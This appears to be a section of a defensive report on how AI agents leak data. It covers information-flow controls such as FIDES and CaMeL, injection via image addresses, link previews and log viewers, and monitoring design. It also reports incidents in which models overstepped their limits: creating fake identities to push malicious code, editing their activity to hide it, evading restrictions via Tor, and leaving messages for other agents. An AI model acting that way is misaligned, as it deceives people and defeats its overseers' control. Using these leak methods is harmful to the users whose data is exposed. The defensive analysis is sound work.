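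Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on 97 AgentDojo tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and 20 succeeded against the best existing probabilistic defence, which removes tools the task doesn't need. With the policies on, no attack succeeded against either FIDES or the ordinary agent. The policies therefore provided the security, and the rest of FIDES was there to let the agent complete more tasks under them.

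The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On a simple average of the four rows, the policies cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES brought it back up to 50%. The paper's headline gain of 8% is the difference between the last two figures. A company considering FIDES would probably care more about the drop from 84% to 50%.

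FIDES completes more tasks with better models. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, it completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%, because o1 was better at working with placeholders. But some failures are inherent in the policies. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity policy is designed to prevent. Software can't tell from the labels that the user wants the agent to follow those instructions.

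The perfect security result also depended on accurate labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. That gives a clean test of the policies, but a company has to label its data without knowing which fields attackers will use.

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that handles bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Following instructions in a malicious report, the agent tries to read a file of passwords and post the contents in a public comment. FIDES lets it read the file but blocks the comment because the file is private. Developers can have FIDES ask for human approval instead of blocking the action, but users may approve requests without reading them.

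The toolkit treats data from any unlabeled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label a customer database, the agent can send its contents anywhere. Microsoft acknowledges this and asks developers whether the default should be stricter. For now, FIDES has the same weakness Rehberger saw in OpenAI's check, since it protects only the parts of a product where developers remembered to apply it.

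### What the labels miss

By default, FIDES checks tool calls but not the agent's replies to the user, which Costa and colleagues treat as harmless. Tallam and Miller similarly criticize CaMeL for not inspecting the agent's final output. This is a serious gap because a reply can contain an image or link that the chat window or messaging app then fetches automatically. Costa and colleagues say developers can extend the checks to replies, but until developers do so, a product that uses FIDES also needs a safe chat window.

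FIDES also guarantees only *explicit secrecy*. It controls the data that the agent copies into a request, but not what an observer can infer from which tools the agent uses, in what order or when. In Microsoft's example, an attacker who can see whether the agent called a tool learns one bit of information. Blocking these leaks too would mean forbidding almost any outside action after the agent had read something private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

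ZombieAgent falls near this boundary. Its addresses contained no private data, but the model chose among them after reading private data. FIDES gives everything a model writes the strictest label of anything it has read, so the chosen address would count as private and the confidentiality policy should block it. Costa and colleagues did not test such an attack. FIDES's labelling also causes much of the lost usefulness, because it marks addresses as private even when they are unrelated to the private data.

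Several later projects extend CaMeL or try to make labels more precise. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The agent plans its possible steps in advance, and a separate model reads the screenshots.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL can fail when agents work together, even if it protects each one. In their test, one agent read a database of job applicants that contained a hostile instruction. A second agent passed a summary to a third, which was supposed to send it to a colleague on Slack. The third agent received the hostile instruction as part of a request from another agent, treated it as trusted, and also emailed the data to an outsider. To prevent this, the researchers had agents send each other instructions and untrusted data separately. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without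 CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the new method. Agents completed fewer tasks with the new method, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) criticises FIDES for treating any path from a data source to a tool as strong evidence that data flowed along it, without examining how the model used the data. *Sightline* (2026) addresses the resulting *label creep*, the build-up of labels from data that did not affect the result. On AgentDojo, its method removed more unnecessary labels than any of the seven alternatives, and the difference was significant for six of them. It also let no attack through a policy on untrusted data. However, it kept the necessary labels in almost all attack cases rather than every one, so a company that uses such a method to let its agents do more work gives up some of the certainty that labels provide.

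## Monitoring agents that might leak data on purpose

CaMeL and FIDES mainly guard against a model following instructions in untrusted text. If a model instead sends data out on purpose, there may be no hostile text for a filter to catch or for an investigator to find afterwards.

A request that leaks data would look the same in the receiving server's log whether the model was deceived or acted on its own initiative, but the model's behaviour beforehand could differ. A deceived model follows instructions that an attacker usually wrote without seeing the victim's system. A model acting on its own initiative could see which tools it had and which requests failed, and then try another method.

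### Which defences depend on the model's intent

Rules on outgoing requests apply regardless of why the model wrote a request, so unlike defences against prompt injection, they don't depend on the model behaving well when the attacker's text is absent.

| Defence | What it needs | Against a deliberate leak |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for hostile instructions | Hostile text in the input | Nothing to find |
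| Training to resist prompt injection | A stranger's instructions to ignore | Does not apply |
| Asking the model what a request is for | A truthful answer | Unreliable |
| Reading the model's reasoning | Reasoning that matches its actions | Useful, but can mislead |
| Human approval | An accurate prompt and an attentive user | Works only if the software, not the model, describes the request |
| Allowlist or index of public addresses | Control over every route out | Works, up to the capacity it leaves open |
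| Information-flow control | Accurate labels | Rules on who may read the data still work |

Information-flow control protects less against a model that leaks data on purpose. If the model leaked without reading any untrusted text, it would not trigger FIDES's rule about such text, so only the labels that specify who may read the data would stop the leak.

In the Silent Egress experiment, warnings in the prompt helped only when the model heeded them, while the allowlist worked whatever the model did.

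Intent affects how much data leaks through the channels that remain open. A capable model leaking on purpose might make fewer mistakes than a deceived one, so developers should plan for leaks that use a channel's full capacity.

### Whether a model would use this route

A leak achieves little unless somebody receives the data. In prompt injection, the attacker runs a server, puts its address in the hostile text and reads the server's log. A model acting alone has no server and nobody to read the log. It could add a password to the URL of an image on a weather site, but the site's staff would have no reason to look for it. The model would need an accomplice who reads the site's log, or a place where it could collect the data itself later.

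Someone who tampers with a model's training can make it leak data on purpose. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) shows that a model trained with a hidden trigger can leak user data through tool calls that look ordinary.

An agent with network tools can also leak data in easier ways than hiding it in an image address, such as uploading a file or publishing a post. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* describes an agent on GitHub that read a file from a private repository (a project's collection of files) and posted its contents publicly. An outsider had deceived that agent, but the case shows that a leak takes little effort when an agent can both read private files and post publicly.

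These are good reasons not to expect an agent that can use the internet freely to leak data through images. They apply less to a model without network tools, which can still leak data through a chat window that loads external images.

Such a leak also leaves no tool call, so a monitor that reads only tool calls would miss it. A monitor that reads only answers would miss leaks through tools, including 95% of the successful Silent Egress attacks. A company that has restricted its agents' tools has more reason to worry about automatic fetches, because they may be the only way left for an agent to leak data.

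### The AI Security Institute incident

The clearest public evidence of models knowingly going beyond their task comes from tests of their hacking ability. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of 122 runs with seven models, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 of these actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

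In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

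AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. The conditions explain how the agents could reach those targets, but not why one of them invented people and hid what it had done. AISI adds that some agents acted this way even with correct instructions.

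AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence at the task and does not describe a model trying to steal data for its own purposes. The incident is therefore evidence that a model may deceive people and break rules to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that it would leak its user's secrets when no task called for it.

AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody had set up a monitor to watch the agents as they worked.

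One agent also left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and material it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. This weakens the argument that a model acting alone has no receiver, because an agent can pass information to other agents without a human accomplice, at least if it can post somewhere they can read.

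### Why asking the model is not enough

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the most serious run at AISI to find out what had led to the attack. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its history into a summary, because a model can take in only so much text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then did one of two things:

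- they let the model carry on with its task, using simulated tools that had no internet access;
- they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Of the other six models they tested, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people.

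A company that asks a model whether it would send customer records to a stranger may get a reassuring answer that does not predict what the model will do during a long task.

Reading the model's reasoning gives more information than asking it questions, but the reasoning can also be misleading. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the maintainer was simulated. One of its arguments was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although human programmers who use Claude also have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the same conclusion, and call this motivated reasoning because that conclusion would have allowed the model to continue.

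Such reasoning can mislead a monitor. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

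Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught these incidents. Monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated and harmless. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action while the agent is working, reliably caught such behaviour.

When monitoring an agent for leaks, timing matters as much as accuracy. A reviewer who reads the agent's reasoning an hour after a leak may understand exactly what happened, but cannot get the data back.

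### How far the evidence goes

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver the code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
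| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was wrong or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be hard to carry out. A model that doesn't attack because the available routes are difficult might still use a much easier one, such as writing an image address.

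The low scores of the newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret, because those models suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of testing explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to training. For GPT-6 Astra, suspicion may instead have raised the score. The model stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt.

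The test set-up also has a large effect on the results. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less in AISI's challenges. The two tests measured somewhat different things, but the gap is still a good reason not to treat any of these percentages as a rate for ordinary use. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to attack anything.

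Anthropic reports that in its four incidents it found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the task and no attempts to evade oversight. That assessment did not cover the AISI incident, where an agent left messages for others and disguised what it had done.

In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a similar case at OpenAI. Several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, accessed the model-sharing site Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on a benchmark of hacking ability.

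**None of these disclosed incidents shows a model choosing, unprompted, to send data out through an image, a link preview or any other automatic fetch.** In the AISI incident, the agents used Tor, GitHub and a file-transfer service, and in the PyPI case the model published a package. These models had internet access, so they had little need to send data through an automatic fetch. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of what a model with restricted tools would do.

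A small leak of this kind might also have gone unnoticed. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It reported no other case as severe as the four incidents, but a single password in an image address might not have counted as severe. Anthropic's first, smaller search missed one of the four incidents because it did not cover the transcripts of that incident.

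### PixelLeak

In September 2026, *PixelLeak*, a report by the security company Glow, described more than 13,000 internal images that coding agents had posted publicly on GitHub. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations. This is the closest published case to a deliberate leak caused by rendering, although there was no attacker and the agents showed no sign of intending to leak anything.

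The developers had asked their agents to change how a program looked and to attach before-and-after screenshots for colleagues to review. GitHub has a service for hosting such images, but it is for people using a browser, and the agents worked from a command line. Screenshots stored in the private repository with the code would not have displayed, because GitHub loads images through a proxy that isn't logged in and so cannot fetch private files. The agents got around this by putting the screenshots in a public repository.

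Glow used Claude Code with Opus 5 and a version of Minesweeper to reproduce the problem. The agent wrote in its reasoning that GitHub's "image proxy fetches anonymously" and concluded that the pictures had to go somewhere public. Glow says this is representative of what happened at many of the organisations, although the reasoning it quotes comes from its own lab.

These agents uploaded the data themselves, whereas the automatic fetch sent the data out in the leaks described in earlier sections. The agents had a legitimate instruction to show somebody a picture, and they found that they could get the automatic fetch to load it by making a public copy.

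An investigator who saw only the upload could not tell whether the agent was careless, deceived or leaking on purpose. The reasoning from Glow's lab would not show which, since a model leaking the images on purpose could give the same explanation. Repeated uploads don't prove intent either. At one software company, over a dozen agents had saved the method as a reusable skill within a week, and they published more than a thousand screenshots and recordings of unreleased features.

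The destination, however, was enough to identify the leak, because internal screenshots were going to a public repository. Most of the companies were not looking there, because in 93% of cases the repository was under an employee's personal username. Glow also warns that automatic scanners check text, not images, so they could miss a billing record in a screenshot. One manufacturer's images, including a customer's billing records, were still public when Glow contacted the company.

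A monitor that waits for evidence of bad intent would have let all of this through. It is more practical to check whether the recipient is allowed to have the data, have the software block the transfer if not, and consider intent afterward.

### What a monitor should record

The monitor has to cover every component that displays, relays or stores the agent's output, not just the agent's tool calls, because text the agent wrote may later cause other software to contact external systems.

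| Component | What can trigger a request | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | An image in an answer | The user's employer, if it monitors the device or network |
| Image proxy or other relay | An address passed to it | The company that runs the relay |
| Messaging app | A link in a message | The app's company, if its servers build the preview |
| Page-opening tool | A tool call | Whoever runs the tool |
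| File storage | A link in a saved file | The storage provider |
| Log viewer | An image in a saved answer | The reviewer's employer, with the same limits |

No single organisation can see all of these requests, but a company can get a more complete record by routing its agents' page and image requests through one service that it runs. Where it cannot see the traffic, as with link previews built on Slack's servers, turning the feature off is safer than relying on the vendor to keep a log.

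For each request, the record should include:

- the component that made it, and the answer, message or file that contained the address;
- the full address, including any second address inside it and any redirects;
- whether the software allowed or blocked it;
- the running total of requests and information sent to that recipient.

**The full address** matters because a permitted site may pass the data on to another site. In SearchLeak, a log of site names would have shown only a visit to Bing.

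**Blocked requests** are some of the best evidence of whether a model is trying to leak data. If an allowlist stops every attempt, a company that logs only successful requests won't see the attempts and may later give the same model more access.

**The total** catches leaks whose individual requests look harmless. An agent could spell out a card number by requesting a series of public addresses, each of which would pass an exact-address check. The monitor should keep a total for each session and a longer-running total for each agent and recipient, because a scheduled task or an assistant with memory can continue a leak in the next session.

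This record will contain secrets, but stripping query strings from it, as .NET does with some logs, would remove the evidence. It is better to keep the full addresses in a separate store that few people can open and give everyone else a redacted copy.

Recording also has to be combined with blocking. AISI's lessons from July include tighter controls on internet access and monitoring that can stop an action as it happens. In October, AISI (2026) added that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The same principle suits a company's own agents because no one has to judge a model's motives while a request is waiting.

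### Working out which kind of sender it was

After the software blocks a request, the company still needs to find out why the model wrote it. If a hostile web page tricked the model, the company should remove the page and check who else has read it. If the model would have tried to leak the data anyway, removing the page won't prevent another attempt, and the company should stop using that model for sensitive work.

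An investigator could use the replay method that AISI and Anthropic used, which would mean restoring the agent to a point before the request, removing the suspicious text, and letting the agent continue with simulated tools. If the attempts stop, the text probably caused them. Otherwise, the investigator has to examine the task, the standing instructions or the model. The investigator needs several runs because a model may act differently each time. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but it continued in most of the replays.

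This works only if the company has kept everything the model read, including page previews and tool results that the user never saw. The model may also notice that the tools are simulated, as GPT-6 Astra usually did. Finding the suspicious text in the record does not by itself prove that it caused the leak.

Interviewing the model adds little reliable evidence. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about possible harm and was more likely to acknowledge it when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

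### A log page that sent out the data

Reviewing a suspicious answer can cause the leak that an earlier defence prevented. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes this flaw in the website where developers inspect the answers OpenAI's models gave in their applications.

PromptArmor built a mock version of the tools banks use to verify customers' identities. The tool combined a customer's private details with material from other sources, one of which contained an attacker's instructions.

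1. A bank employee asked the tool a question, and the model wrote a Markdown image with the customer's details in its address.
2. A second model, which checked answers before the tool displayed them, flagged this one and blocked it. No data had left.
3. A developer opened the flagged conversation in OpenAI's log viewer to find out what had gone wrong.
4. The log viewer rendered the Markdown, and the developer's browser requested the image. **The data left at this point.** It included passport details and financial information.

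The application's defence had worked. The developer could have chosen a different one, such as a Content Security Policy (CSP), removing images from answers or showing only plain text, and it would have made no difference. Each of these protects only the application's own window, and the log viewer was a separate window whose display code OpenAI controlled.

Good defences could even make a developer more likely to review an answer. PromptArmor shows an answer in Perplexity, an AI search product, that was almost empty after the software removed an image. A user may well give such an answer a thumbs-down, which in many applications sends it to a developer for review.

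The same insecure display appeared in the preview pages where developers test new chats, assistants and agents on OpenAI's platform, and in a starter application that OpenAI provides for developers to build on.

PromptArmor reported the flaw through Bugcrowd on 17 November 2025 and answered several rounds of questions. Bugcrowd closed the report as "Not applicable" on 4 December, but OpenAI had not seen it. After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI confirmed the flaw and reopened the report on 22 January 2026, with a fix under way. PromptArmor's account does not record whether or when OpenAI finished the fix.

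An outside attacker deceived the model in this demonstration, but the flaw matters at least as much for deliberate leaks. Reviewers open the answers that look suspicious, so a log page that loads images can leak output that was blocked earlier. The request comes from the reviewer's computer, perhaps days later, so checking the original session for outgoing traffic won't reveal it.

### How reviewers should read an agent's output

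Reviewers need a display that fetches nothing. The safest basic version shows the model's answer as plain text, with the Markdown and HTML code visible and links disabled. This also suits review better, because reviewers can read the addresses in the code.

The viewer should show logs as plain text, but somebody may later add formatted headings or diagrams to make long logs easier to read. The page should therefore also have a CSP that blocks all outside images and other resources. For the most sensitive logs, the company can put the viewer on a machine without internet access, so that a mistake in the display code can't send data to the internet.

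Sometimes a reviewer has to see what the user saw, for example to judge whether a fake login button looked convincing. The software can render the answer in an isolated environment, with blank boxes in place of external images, and show the reviewer only a screenshot.

The same care is needed when sharing a suspicious answer. If a reviewer pastes an address from it into Slack for a colleague, Slack's servers may fetch the page for a preview and complete the leak. An automatic alert that quotes the answer in an email or chat channel can cause the same leak. Alerts should instead give the conversation's reference number, so that colleagues can open it in the safe viewer. If someone must quote the address, they should attach it as a text file or break it up so that software does not recognise it as a link.
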